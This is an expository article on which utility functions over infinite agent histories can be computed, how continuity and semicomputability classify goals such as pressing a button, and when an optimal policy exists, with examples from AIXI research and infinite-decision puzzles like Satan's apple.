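# Computability and continuity constraints on utility functions over infinite histories

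## What is a utility function over infinite histories, and when can it be computed?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected number. An outcome may be something small, like a lottery prize, or an infinite history, which is a course of events that never ends. Theorists who study agents with no fixed task or stopping time usually work with infinite histories. No computer can read all of an infinite history, so a program can compute a utility function over such histories only if the function is continuous. Roughly, this means that events late enough in the history make arbitrarily little difference to its utility. Some very ordinary goals fail this condition, including one as simple as "press the button on some day".

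### Agents, histories and policies

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes it in a very general form. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and usually a reward, a number measuring success. If the agent is a robot, its actions are motor commands and outgoing data packets, and its observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors. The environment is whatever produces the percepts. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts, and a complete history is an infinite one. Leike makes the important assumption that the agent has only finitely many possible actions and percepts, because it emits and receives a finite amount of information at each step.

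A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, after every finite history. The environment gives each possible percept a probability, which can depend on the whole history so far and on the latest action. Together, the policy and environment produce a probability distribution over histories. The probability of a particular finite beginning is the product of the policy's probability for each action in it and the environment's probability for each percept. By a standard theorem of measure theory, these probabilities also determine the probabilities of sets of complete histories. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utility function over complete histories, weighted by this distribution.

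In the button example, the agent either presses or waits on each day, and the environment always sends back the same blank percept. A history can then be written as a string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each day on which the agent presses. The button goal is the utility function that gives 1 to every complete history with at least one press and 0 to the history 0000…, in which the agent waits forever. Suppose a policy presses with probability 1/4 on the first day, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. The probability of no press by the end of day one is 3/4, by the end of day two it is 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3, and by the end of day T it is (T + 2)/(2T + 2). This falls towards 1/2 as T grows, so the agent waits forever with probability 1/2, and the policy's expected utility is 1/2. A policy that tosses a fair coin every day and presses on heads has expected utility 1.

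No actual agent lasts forever, but there are two reasons to use infinite histories. First, any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. An agent with a finite horizon m, as Leike defines it, does not care what happens after step m, and there is seldom a good reason to choose m over m + 1. Second, a cut-off makes the questions about computation trivial. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), a study of Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, points out that only finitely many policies differ within the first m interactions. Finitely many bits therefore encode the best one, and some program computes it, even if nobody knows which program. The same is true of utility functions. A program can check whether an agent achieved the goal "press the button by day 10,000" by reading 10,000 days of its history, and computability becomes a problem only when the goal has no deadline.

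*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) scores each finite beginning of a history and defines the utility of the complete history as the limit of those scores, assuming that the limit exists. The limit may not exist. If a beginning scores 1 when its last action was a press and 0 when it was a wait, an agent that presses every other day generates the scores 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which have no limit, so the history has no utility. A utility function defined directly on complete histories avoids this problem because it gives every history a value. But it still depends only on the interaction between agent and environment, so it cannot distinguish two worlds that give the agent the same percepts. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc uses utility functions that depend on percepts alone, and admits that this resembles a person who cares about perceiving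 family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves.

### What a program has to do

A program can read a complete history only one step at a time, and it can print only approximations of most real numbers. A utility function U is therefore called computable if a single program, given any complete history h and any whole number n, reads as much of h as it needs, halts, and prints a rational number q with |U(h) − q| ≤ 2^−n. For n = 10, the answer must be within about a thousandth of the true value. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives the same definition for a Turing machine that reads an endless input tape and writes an endless sequence of approximations.

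De Blanc gives an equivalent definition that is often easier to picture. After each step of the history, one program issues a lower bound on the final utility and another issues an upper bound. The bounds must hold for every possible continuation, and along every history both must converge to the true value. Anyone who has such bounds can get an answer of any accuracy by waiting until the gap is small enough. In the other direction, an approximating program yields bounds, since an answer q at accuracy n shows that the utility lies between q − 2^−n and q + 2^−n. Applied to the button goal while the agent is still waiting, the best lower bound is 0 and the best upper bound is 1, on day ten and on day ten million alike. (The lower bound does converge to the right value on every history, so the goal has half of the required property, which goes by the name of lower semicomputability.)

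The standard utility function of reinforcement learning passes easily. Let the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … lie between 0 and 1, and let the utility be the discounted sum r₀ + 0.9 r₁ + 0.81 r₂ + …, in which each reward counts nine tenths as much as the one before. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. After H steps a program knows exactly what the first H rewards contribute. The remaining rewards add at least nothing and at most

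0.9^H + 0.9^(H+1) + 0.9^(H+2) + … = 10 × 0.9^H.

For H = 65 this is about 0.0106, and for H = 66 about 0.0096. So the first 66 steps determine the total to within 0.01, whatever happens afterwards, and each further decimal place takes about 22 more steps. Leike's "effective horizon", the number of steps that carries all but a fraction ε of the total weight, is also 66 here, because an error of 0.01 out of a possible 10 gives ε = 0.001, and the logarithm of 0.001 to the base 0.9, rounded up, is 66. A more patient agent, with a discount of 0.99, needs 917 steps for the same accuracy.

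This also works when rewards depend on past events. Yang and colleagues apply the same bound to reward machines, in which a finite automaton tracks what has happened and sets the reward accordingly, so that a fire on the third day can change what a goal is worth on the fiftieth. If no reward exceeds r in size and the discount is γ, the steps after H contribute at most r γ^H/(1 − γ). That bound is reliable, but the explicit formula for H in their pseudocode fails for every discount between 1/2 and 1, because it rounds the base-2 logarithm of γ up to zero and then divides by it.

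### Why every computable utility function is continuous

Suppose that some program computes the button goal, and we run it on the history 0000… with accuracy 1/4. The true value is 0, so the program must halt and print a number no greater than 1/4. By the time it halts, it has read only finitely many days, all among the first N for some N. If we run it instead on the history in which the agent waits for N days and presses on day N + 1, it reads the same entries and prints the same number. But this second history has utility 1, so an answer within 1/4 of the true value must be at least 3/4. No number is both at most 1/4 and at least 3/4, so no such program exists.

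*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses a version of the goal that assigns utility 10 to a press and −10 to endless waiting. The obvious program searches for the first press, and on the all-zero history it searches forever. The argument above assumes only that the program halts, so it shows that a cleverer program does no better.

The same argument works for any computable U. Let h be any complete history and ε any positive number. Choose n large enough that 2^−n is at most ε/2, and run the program for U on h with accuracy n. It reads the first N steps of h, for some N, then prints q and halts. It also prints q on every history h′ that agrees with h for those N steps. U(h) and U(h′) are therefore both within ε/2 of q, and so within ε of each other. Histories that agree for long enough thus have utilities as close as we like, which is what it means for U to be continuous.

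The proof needs the factor of two because two histories that agree on everything the program reads get the same answer. If that answer is accurate to within ε for both, their utilities can still differ by up to 2ε. In the discounted example, a program that adds half of the largest possible remainder to the partial sum is accurate to within 0.01 after 59 steps, but two histories that agree for those 59 steps can differ in utility by almost 0.02.

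"Continuous" has its ordinary mathematical meaning here, which depends on how we measure the distance between histories. Two histories are close if they share a long beginning. Yang and colleagues use the usual distance, 2^−L, where L is the number of steps for which the two histories agree before they first differ. A history with a press on day one is at distance 1 from 0000…, the maximum. A history whose first press comes on day eleven is at distance 2^−10, about a thousandth. Agreement after the first difference doesn't affect the distance, so two histories that differ only on the first day are still at distance 1. The resulting space is called Cantor space. Its basic open sets, called cylinder sets, each consist of all the histories that begin with a particular finite sequence.

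The button goal's utility function is discontinuous only at 0000…, the history with no press. Histories whose first press comes on day 1, 2, 3 and so on get ever closer to 0000…, yet each has utility 1 while 0000… has utility 0. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states continuity as a requirement that the best and worst utility among all continuations of a history's first n steps both converge to the history's own utility as n grows. Along 0000…, the best is always 1 and the worst always 0, so the requirement fails. Along any history with a press, the two are equal from the day of the first press onwards. The jump disappears if the value of a press shrinks towards 0 with delay, for example if a first press on day t has utility 0.9^(t−1) and no press has utility 0. This function is computable, but it represents a different goal, since a first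 press on day 45 or later has utility less than 0.01, almost the same as no press.

More computing power would not remove the continuity constraint. In *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity*, Ziegler considers machines with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program ever halts. The functions these machines compute are still continuous. When the answer depends on what happens after day N, a machine that has seen only the first N days lacks the information it needs, and the oracle does not supply it. An oracle for the halting problem could settle the button goal if the machine were given a program that generates the history, but the machine receives the history one day at a time.

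### One horizon for all histories

So far, the number of steps that a program must read may depend on the history. For the discounted sum, 66 steps were enough for every sequence of rewards. With finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function has such a bound. For each error ε, there is one horizon H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps have utilities within ε of each other. This is called uniform continuity. Yang and colleagues derive it from the Heine–Cantor theorem, but a direct argument is short.

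Fix ε, and call a finite beginning loose if two of its continuations differ in utility by more than ε. If a beginning is loose, so is every shorter beginning of it, since the same two continuations also extend the shorter one. Suppose there were loose beginnings of every length. They would form an infinite tree in which each beginning branches into finitely many one-step extensions. By Kőnig's lemma, an infinite tree with finite branching contains an infinite path, which here is a complete history whose beginnings are all loose. But U is continuous at that history, so after some number of steps every continuation has a utility within ε/2 of the history's own. No two of these continuations can differ by more than ε, so the beginning at that point is not loose, which is a contradiction. Therefore, from some length H on, no beginning is loose.

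For a computable utility function, a program can also find a suitable H, as Yang and colleagues state in their Theorem 4. Starting with H = 1, it runs the utility program on every beginning of length H. If any run tries to read a step beyond the end, it increases H by 1 and repeats the test. It stops at the first H for which every run halts without trying to read further. Their pseudocode requests answers of accuracy ε, which guarantees only that histories with the same beginning have utilities within 2ε of each other, so it should request ε/2. They also don't prove that the search ends. If it never ended, then by Kőnig's lemma there would be a complete history on which the utility program never stopped reading, which is impossible because a program that computes U halts on every history. *Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability* (2009) uses the same kind of exhaustive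 search for functions that turn one infinite binary sequence into another.

This method can find the horizon in principle but is impractical. With only two possible entries per day, there are 2^66 beginnings of length 66, about 7 × 10^19. For a discounted sum, a line of algebra gives the horizon.

The horizon lets us approximate a continuous utility function with a finite table. For each beginning of length H, Yang and colleagues take the history that continues by repeating a fixed state-action pair forever, and use its utility for every history with that beginning. The error is at most ε. If the probabilities assigned by the policy and environment are also computable, we can compute the policy's expected utility to any accuracy by multiplying the probability of each of the finitely many beginnings by its table entry and summing the results.

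The table also shows that a continuous utility function is bounded. For ε = 1, there are finitely many beginnings of length H, and so finitely many representatives, one of which has the highest utility, M. Every complete history has a utility within 1 of some representative's, so none exceeds M + 1. The same reasoning gives a lower bound. Yang and colleagues assume bounded functions so that expected values exist, but every continuous function already satisfies this assumption.

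These results fail if the agent can receive infinitely many different percepts. Suppose the first percept can be any positive integer k. The utility function that returns k is computable after one step but unbounded. The function that returns 1 if the agent presses on day k, and 0 otherwise, is computable and bounded, but no fixed horizon is long enough to compute it for every k.

De Blanc's framework allows infinitely many percepts. He considers an agent that gives every computable environment at least some positive probability that a program can compute from the environment's description. He also assumes that the agent's utility function is unbounded, in the sense that for any level of utility, a program can find a beginning of a history that guarantees at least that much. He proves that the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, so the agent cannot use it to choose.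 With finitely many percepts, an unbounded utility function is still possible, but it must be discontinuous. An example is the number of the day on which a lamp first lights, or 0 if it never does, and de Blanc's theorem applies to that function too. He suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy.

A continuous utility function can be uncomputable. Number all computer programs, and let the utility of a history be the sum of 2^−t over the days t on which the agent presses the button and program t eventually halts. Days after H contribute at most 2^−H in total, so the function is continuous. If it were also computable, a program could compute the utility of the history with a single press on day t to within 2^−(t+2), which is accurate enough to distinguish 2^−t from 0. It could therefore decide, for any t, whether program t halts, and Turing proved that no program can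 do this.

Such examples look artificial. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* calls continuous but uncomputable functions of real numbers "pathological" and finds that the standard continuous functions are computable. Ziegler shows that a function defined on all infinite strings, with infinite strings as values, is continuous if and only if some oracle makes it computable. Enough computing power would therefore make any continuous function computable, but not the button goal, because it is not continuous.

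## Which goals can finite observation confirm, refute or leave unsettled?

A press confirms the button goal on the day it happens. But while the agent waits, an observer can never rule out a later press, which is why no program computes the goal. Some other goals can be refuted by finite observation but never confirmed, and some can be neither confirmed nor refuted.

A utility function U is lower semicomputable if some program, reading a complete history h step by step, prints an endless list of rational numbers that never decrease and that converge to U(h). As Wyeth and Hutter point out, the program has read only a finite beginning of h when it prints each number, so that number is a lower bound on U for every history with the same beginning. But nobody can tell from the numbers printed so far how far U(h) lies above the latest one.

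U is upper semicomputable if −U is lower semicomputable. The estimates of U then never rise, and each is an upper bound on its value. A function that is both lower and upper semicomputable is computable, because the two lists of estimates provide the converging lower and upper bounds in de Blanc's definition.

### Five goals

Each of the following goals has utility 1 if the agent achieves it and 0 if it does not.

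"Press by day 30" is computable, like every goal with a deadline.

"Press on some day" is lower semicomputable. A program can print 0 after each day of waiting and 1 from the first press onwards. On 0000… it prints 0 forever, which is correct. No program can also approach the value from above, because the goal would then be computable, which it is not.

"Never press" is the reverse. The program prints 1 after each day of waiting and 0 from the first press onwards, so the goal is upper semicomputable but not lower semicomputable.

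No program can estimate the utility of "press infinitely often" from below or from above. The utility is 1 if the agent presses infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If a program could estimate it from below, its rising estimates for an agent that presses every day would exceed 1/2 after some number of days N. An agent that presses for those N days and then stops forever would get the same estimate, but its utility is 0, so the estimate is not a lower bound. Estimates from above fail for an agent that always waits. They must drop below 1/2 after some number of days, but the agent could then start pressing every day, which would make its utility 1.

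For the last goal, let each day also bring a reward of 0 or 1. The agent succeeds if, from some day on, the average of all its rewards so far stays above 1/2. This goal is also neither lower nor upper semicomputable, because no finite beginning guarantees success or failure. If the rewards are 1 for the first 1,000 days and 0 ever after, the average falls to exactly 1/2 on day 2,000 and is lower from then on. If they are 0 for the first 1,000 days and 1 ever after, the average passes 1/2 on day 2,001 and stays above it. Using the long-run average itself as the utility has the same problem, since endless rewards of 1 bring it to 1 and endless rewards of 0 bring it to 0, whatever came before.

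A weaker requirement is that a program's guesses converge to the utility, even if they rise and fall on the way. Functions that meet it are called limit computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop whenever we like for a preliminary answer of unknown quality. "Press on some day" and "never press" are both limit computable, because the guesses change at most once.

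"Press infinitely often" fails even this. For any program that guesses its utility, we can construct a history on which the program fails. The agent presses daily, for at least one day, until a guess exceeds 2/3. This must happen, because an agent that kept pressing would have utility 1. The agent then waits until a guess falls below 1/3, which must also happen, because an agent that kept waiting would have utility 0. Repeating these two steps forever gives a history with infinitely many presses, along which the guesses never converge. Alternating stretches of rewards of 1 and 0 defeat any program for the average-reward goal in the same way. An oracle for the halting problem would not help either.

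### Safety, liveness and a finer classification

Computer scientists met the same distinctions when they tried to prove that programs behave correctly. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of runs. It is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning whose continuations all lie outside the set too. Mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use the same resource at once, is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo a violation. "Never press" is also a safety property, since the first press violates it permanently.

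A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a history can be continued so that the whole history satisfies it. Termination is a liveness property, because a program that has not yet stopped may still stop. In the topology of the previous section, the safety properties are exactly the closed sets, whose complements are unions of cylinder sets. The liveness properties are the dense sets, which contain at least one history from every cylinder set.

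Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose the agent can also smash a vase, and its goal is to press at least once without smashing the vase first. The safety part is "no smashing before the first press", and the liveness part is "press at some point". An observer sees the goal succeed if the agent presses first, and fail if it smashes the vase first. If the agent never does either, no finite observation settles whether the goal is met.

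However, liveness is a poor guide to what an observer can find out. "Press on some day", "press infinitely often" and the average-reward goal are all liveness properties, but observation can confirm only the first. Alpern and Schneider also show that, when there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, "never press" is the conjunction of "wait every day from some day on" and "either never press, or press every day from some day on". No finite observation can refute either of these, but a single press refutes their conjunction.

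Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, give a classification that does separate these goals. They start with a set Φ of finite beginnings, such as all those that end with a press, and an observer can check on any given day whether the history so far belongs to Φ. A complete history can then meet four different conditions:

- all its beginnings belong to Φ (a safety property);
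- at least one does (a guarantee property);
- infinitely many do (a recurrence property);
- all but finitely many do (a persistence property).

In the table, t and m stand for days. If Φ contains the beginnings that end with a press, the conditions become "press every day", "press on some day", "press infinitely often" and "press every day from some day on". If Φ contains the beginnings with an average reward above 1/2, the persistence property is the average-reward goal. Manna and Pnueli prove that guarantee properties are exactly the open sets, recurrence properties are exactly the countable intersections of open sets, and persistence properties are exactly the countable unions of closed sets.

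| Goal | Semicomputable | Kind of set | Quantifiers | What a finite observer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press by day N | From below and above | Open and closed | There is a t ≤ N with a press | Success or failure, by day N |
| Press on some day | From below only | Open (guarantee) | There is a t with a press | Success, but never failure |
| Never press | From above only | Closed (safety) | For every t, no press | Failure, but never success |
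| Press infinitely often | Neither | Countable intersection of open sets (recurrence) | For every m there is a t > m with a press | Neither |
| Average reward above 1/2 from some day on | Neither | Countable union of closed sets (persistence) | There is an m such that for every t > m the average exceeds 1/2 | Neither |

Changing the details of a goal can move it to another row. If the average only has to be at least 1/2 in the limit, so that it may approach 1/2 from below, the definition needs three alternating quantifiers: for every margin, there is a day such that on all later days the average is at most that margin below 1/2.

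An open set of successful histories also does not guarantee that a program can confirm success. Suppose, with programs numbered as before, that the goal is for the agent's first press to fall on a day t for which program t never halts. The set of successful histories is open because the days up to the first press already determine success. If a program could estimate this utility from below, its estimates on a history with a first press on day t would eventually exceed 1/2 if and only if program t never halts. Running this estimator alongside program t until the estimate exceeds 1/2 or program t halts would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The utility function is therefore lower semicontinuous, meaning that histories close to a given one cannot be much worse than it, but not lower semicomputable.

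### What an agent with lower-semicomputable values can want

Suppose U and V are lower semicomputable, with rising estimates u₁, u₂, … and v₁, v₂, …. The sums u₁ + v₁, u₂ + v₂, … also rise and converge to U + V, so U + V is lower semicomputable. The same argument works for the larger of U and V, the smaller of the two, and any positive rational multiple of either. For goals with utility 0 or 1, the larger value is 1 when at least one goal is achieved, and the smaller is 1 when both are. This matches Manna and Pnueli's finding that the guarantee properties are closed under union and intersection.

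Some infinite combinations of lower semicomputable utilities are also lower semicomputable. Let U_m be 1 if the agent presses at least m times and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum ½U₁ + ¼U₂ + ⅛U₃ + … equals 1 − 2^−n if the agent presses exactly n times, and 1 if it presses infinitely often. A program can estimate the sum from below by counting presses. The sum is a partial substitute for the goal "press infinitely often", since only infinitely many presses give the full utility of 1, but thirty presses come within a billionth of 1. The minimum of finitely many of the U_m is also lower semicomputable, but the greatest lower bound of all of them is the goal "press infinitely often", which is not.

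If U is lower semicomputable, then −U is upper semicomputable but in general not lower semicomputable, because negation turns rising estimates into falling ones. For the same reason, the difference of two lower-semicomputable functions need not be lower semicomputable. The constant 1 and the button goal are both lower semicomputable, but 1 minus the button goal is "never press", which is not. Subtracting a computable function preserves lower semicomputability. The difference of any two lower-semicomputable functions is still limit computable, since the differences between their estimates, u₁ − v₁, u₂ − v₂, …, converge even though they may rise and fall.

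An agent restricted to this class can value an event happening at some time, but in general it cannot value the event never happening. Suppose an agent assigns utility 5 to never pressing and at most 4 to every history with a press, however late. If its utility function were lower semicomputable, the estimates on 0000… would exceed 4.5 after some N days of waiting. Every history whose first press comes after day N would then also have utility above 4.5, which contradicts the maximum of 4. The agent can still penalise a press if the penalty shrinks toward zero as the press comes later. For example, the function that gives −0.9^(t−1) to a first press on day t and 0 to no press is computable, and an agent that maximises it wants any press to come as late as possible.

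Upper-semicomputable functions, by contrast, can express lasting prohibitions but not open-ended achievements. Manna and Pnueli describe a familiar mistake in specifying programs, which is to require that no two processes ever use a shared resource at once but not that each process eventually gets its turn. A program that never lets any process use the resource meets this specification.

### Should an agent's values be lower semicomputable?

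One argument for allowing goals that finite observation can confirm but not refute is that later events cannot undo an achievement. Suppose an outcome is worth 2 if a running machine ever halts. An agent can gather evidence about the machine, act on that evidence, and know that it has the 2 when the machine stops. The computability requirement that Demski criticises in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* excludes this utility function only because a failure to halt takes forever to observe.

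Suppose instead that the machine is a cooling pump and its halting lowers utility by 2. The utility function is then upper semicomputable but not lower semicomputable, and the agent can gather evidence and observe the halting just as well as before. The argument therefore gives no reason to admit open-ended gains and exclude open-ended losses. An agent that cares about both needs at least the limit-computable functions.

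Another argument for lower semicomputable utilities is that they match the beliefs of ideal agents such as AIXI. In algorithmic probability, Solomonoff's prior assigns to a string the chance that a universal computer, fed random bits as its program, produces output that begins with that string. We can estimate this probability from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Each new 20-bit program that produces the string adds 2^−20, but we never know how much probability is still missing. *On the Computability of AIXI* notes that the prior is lower semicomputable but not computable, and that the mixture of environments AIXI uses to make predictions is also lower semicomputable. If utilities are lower semicomputable, expected utility can be too, under conditions that Wyeth and Hutter work out.

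The match is imperfect because probabilities are never negative, so new evidence can only add to the total, while utilities have no natural lower bound. Wyeth and Hutter observe that reversing the sign of nonnegative rewards typically makes a policy's expected utility upper semicomputable instead of lower semicomputable, although the discounted reward sum itself is computable with either sign.

Wyeth and Hutter assume lower semicomputability, alongside continuity, as a premise of one of their theorems, and do not propose it as a norm for values. Together the two premises exclude the button goal, but they admit some uncomputable functions, including the earlier example in which a press on day t earns 2^−t if program t eventually halts. In his post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Cole Wyeth hopes that the work will place some constraints on reasonable utility functions for variants of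 AIXI, but he does not claim that an agent's values must be lower semicomputable. In their paper, Wyeth and Hutter say they plan to study a larger class of utility functions, including some that are harder to compute.

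## When does a best policy exist?

An agent that maximises expected utility must choose a policy that no other policy beats. If it has only finitely many policies, at least one of them has the highest expected utility. But an agent with an endless future has infinitely many policies, and their expected utilities can approach a limit that none of them reaches. Continuity of the utility function rules this out, but lower semicomputability does not.

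### The existence argument

We need only consider deterministic policies. An agent that randomises could toss all its coins in advance and then follow the resulting deterministic policy. Its expected utility is therefore an average over deterministic policies, and at least one of them does at least as well as the average.

A deterministic policy picks one action after every finite history. There are finitely many histories of each length, so we can list them all, shortest first, and write a policy as an infinite sequence of actions, one for each history. Let S be the least upper bound of the expected utilities of all policies, and take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach S. Because there are finitely many actions, infinitely many policies in the sequence agree on the first action. We keep those, then keep infinitely many of them that agree on the second action, and so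 on down the list. The actions chosen this way make up a policy π*. For any number of steps H, some policies arbitrarily late in the original sequence make the same decisions as π* for the first H steps. The same argument shows that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy, which means that the set of policies is compact.

Now let the utility function be continuous. For any ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that the first H steps of a history fix its utility to within ε. Two policies that make the same decisions for H steps assign the same probability to every possible first H steps, so their expected utilities differ by at most ε. Some policy late in the sequence agrees with π* for H steps and has an expected utility above S − ε, so the expected utility of π* is above S − 2ε. Since this holds for every ε, π* has expected utility S, and no policy does better.

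The environment's probabilities can be anything, computable or not. But the argument does not show how to find π*, because it depends on knowing which actions occur infinitely often in the sequence.

Wyeth and Hutter rely on the same two facts, compactness and continuity, when they replace AIXI's rewards with a general utility function. They say they must require a type of continuity for an optimal policy to exist. Continuity is sufficient for this, but not necessary.

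### Upper semicontinuity is enough

A utility function is upper semicontinuous if histories close to a given one cannot be much better than it. With finitely many actions and percepts, such a function has an upper bound. Otherwise, we could find a sequence of histories with utilities above 1, 2, 3 and so on. Some subsequence would converge to a history h, so there would be histories arbitrarily close to h with arbitrarily high utility, which contradicts upper semicontinuity. Suppose the function also has a lower bound, so that every policy has a finite expected utility.

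For each H, let U_H(h) be the least upper bound of the utilities of all histories that share their first H steps with h. This is an optimistic score, which assumes that everything after step H goes as well as possible. It has three useful properties:

- U_H depends only on the first H steps, so it is continuous.
- It is never below U.
- As H grows it falls towards U, because U is upper semicontinuous.

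V_H(π) is the expected value of U_H under a policy π, and V(π) is the policy's true expected utility. V_H(π) also falls towards V(π) as H grows, by a standard theorem on limits of averages.

We construct π* as before. For any fixed H, V_H is a continuous function of the policy, so V_H(π*) is the limit of V_H along the subsequence that converges to π*. For each policy in the subsequence, V_H is at least the true expected utility, and these expected utilities approach S. Hence V_H(π*) is at least S for every H, and so is its limit V(π*).

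It follows that "never press" has a best policy in every environment, even one that can trip the button by accident, because some policy minimizes the probability of a press. Reversing the sign of the utility function shows that lower semicontinuity guarantees a worst policy.

### A button that pays more for waiting

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which no best policy exists. The agent can press or wait, and only its first press is rewarded. A first press on day t brings an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, so pressing on day 2 brings 0.5 and pressing on day 100 brings 0.99. Never pressing brings nothing. Whatever day t the agent chooses, pressing a day later would bring 1/(t(t + 1)) more. The least upper bound on expected reward is 1, and no policy reaches it. Randomising does not help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

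The policies "press on day 1", "press on day 2" and so on converge to "never press", because each agrees with "never press" for longer than the one before. Their utilities approach 1, but "never press" has utility 0. The function is therefore not upper semicontinuous at 0000…, the history in which the agent waits forever.

It is nonetheless lower semicomputable, because the program that estimates the button goal from below also works here if it prints 1 − 1/t instead of 1 after a first press on day t. Wyeth and Hutter remark in a footnote that lower semicomputability implies only lower semicontinuity in general. Lower semicontinuity guarantees a worst policy but not a best one, and here the worst policies are to press on day 1 or never.

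Whether a best policy exists depends on the value of never pressing. If we raise it from 0 to 1, the function becomes continuous and never pressing is the best policy. If we raise it above 1, the function becomes discontinuous again but remains upper semicontinuous, and never pressing is still best. For any value below 1, there is no best policy.

Demski's version of the button goal, with utility 10 for a press on any day and −10 for never pressing, is also discontinuous at 0000…, but it has many best policies because pressing on any fixed day gives the maximum utility of 10. The discontinuity doesn't prevent a best policy from existing here because the agent can reach the maximum without delaying the press ever longer.

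Whether a discontinuous utility function has a best policy can also depend on the environment. Suppose utility is 1 if a lamp ever lights and 0 otherwise. If pressing a button always lights the lamp, pressing it immediately is a best policy. Now suppose that only the first press has any effect, and that on day t it lights the lamp with probability 1 − 1/t. A first press on day t then has expected utility 1 − 1/t, so waiting another day is always better, but never pressing gives 0, and no best policy exists. This cannot happen with a continuous or upper-semicontinuous utility function.

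### EverBetter Wine and Satan's Apple

Philosophers have studied choices of this kind since at least 1983, when John Pollock published a puzzle about EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes Pollock as asking when we should drink it. If the pleasure of drinking it has an upper limit that it never reaches, the problem has the same structure as Wyeth and Hutter's button example. If the pleasure grows without limit, the expected utilities have no upper bound.

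Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss several such puzzles, including one of their own about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take any of them, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she does better to take piece 1 whatever she does with the others, because adding one piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. The same holds for every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

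In terms of utility functions, let piece n be a fraction 2^−n of the apple, and let Eve's utility be the fraction she eats, minus 2 if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking the first N pieces is worth 1 − 2^−N. She can improve any finite selection by adding a piece, and every infinite selection is worth −1 or less, so no selection is best. The function is discontinuous everywhere, because there are infinite selections arbitrarily close to any finite one that are worth almost 2 less, and finite selections arbitrarily close to any infinite one that are worth almost 2 more. It is also bounded, so requiring bounded utilities would not remove the puzzle.

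Arntzenius and colleagues trace Satan's mistake to a principle that is sound in finite cases. If you are choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and your green trousers go better than any others with every possible combination of the remaining clothes, then the best outfit must include them, since any outfit without them could be improved by swapping them in. They conclude that in infinite cases, rationality does not require an agent to take an option just because it is better whatever the agent does about the rest. But their wardrobe proof requires only that a best outfit exists. If Eve's utility were upper semicontinuous, a best selection would exist, and it would contain every piece that is better to take whatever she does about the others. Without the threat of expulsion, for example, her utility is continuous and taking the whole apple is best.

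*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls the general pattern "discontinuity at infinity", a failure of upper semicontinuity in which a sequence of choices converges to a limit choice worth much less than the limit of their utilities. The paper also observes that agents in these situations are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look favourable but together leave the agent worse off. Suppose an agent plans to press Wyeth and Hutter's button on day 2, which is worth 1/2. On each day from then on, a dealer offers to let it press tomorrow instead of today, in exchange for half the utility gained by waiting. If the agent accepts every offer, it pays 1/4 in total and never presses. It would have done better to accept any finite number of offers, including none, and then press.

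### Settling for a policy that is good enough

When no policy is best, one response is to accept one that is nearly best. By the definition of a least upper bound, any bounded utility function, however discontinuous, has a policy within ε of its least upper bound for every positive ε. With Wyeth and Hutter's button, a first press on any day t ≥ 1/ε is close enough, so an agent that will accept a shortfall of 0.01 can press on day 100. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly advise someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan to pick a very large number, when utility rises with length of life but has an upper bound. The choice of ε is still arbitrary, because a smaller one always gives a better policy, but the agent knows how much it can lose.

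The agent has to apply this standard to whole policies. Suppose it instead accepts any action after which it can still get a total within 0.01 of the best attainable. Waiting is then always acceptable, because totals as close to 1 as we like remain within reach, so the agent may never press. If the agent stops waiting once another day would gain less than 0.01, it presses on day 10, when another day would add 1/110. It then gets 0.9, which is 0.1 short of 1, or ten times the 0.01 threshold.

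If the wine improves without limit, there is no upper bound to be close to. Arntzenius and colleagues then offer only a ranking, on which asking for two years of life is better than asking for one. Randomised plans raise a further difficulty because their expected utility can be infinite. Suppose the wine is worth t in year t, and someone opens it in year 2^k with probability 2^−k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Waiting one more year would be better whichever year comes up, but the expected utility of that plan is also infinite, so comparing the two expectations cannot show that it is better.

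Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, rejects optimal plans for a different reason. Most plans cover only part of what an agent will do, and we can usually improve them by adding steps towards an unrelated goal. For example, if a robot should deliver a document to office 1 rather than office 2, delivering it to office 2 and then recharging its battery would be better than either. Almost every plan therefore has a better competitor. Plans for the agent's whole existence, which correspond to policies, escape this objection, but Pollock thinks they are far too large to construct. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for about 10^90 situations. The button shows that even an agent with unlimited planning ability may have no best policy.

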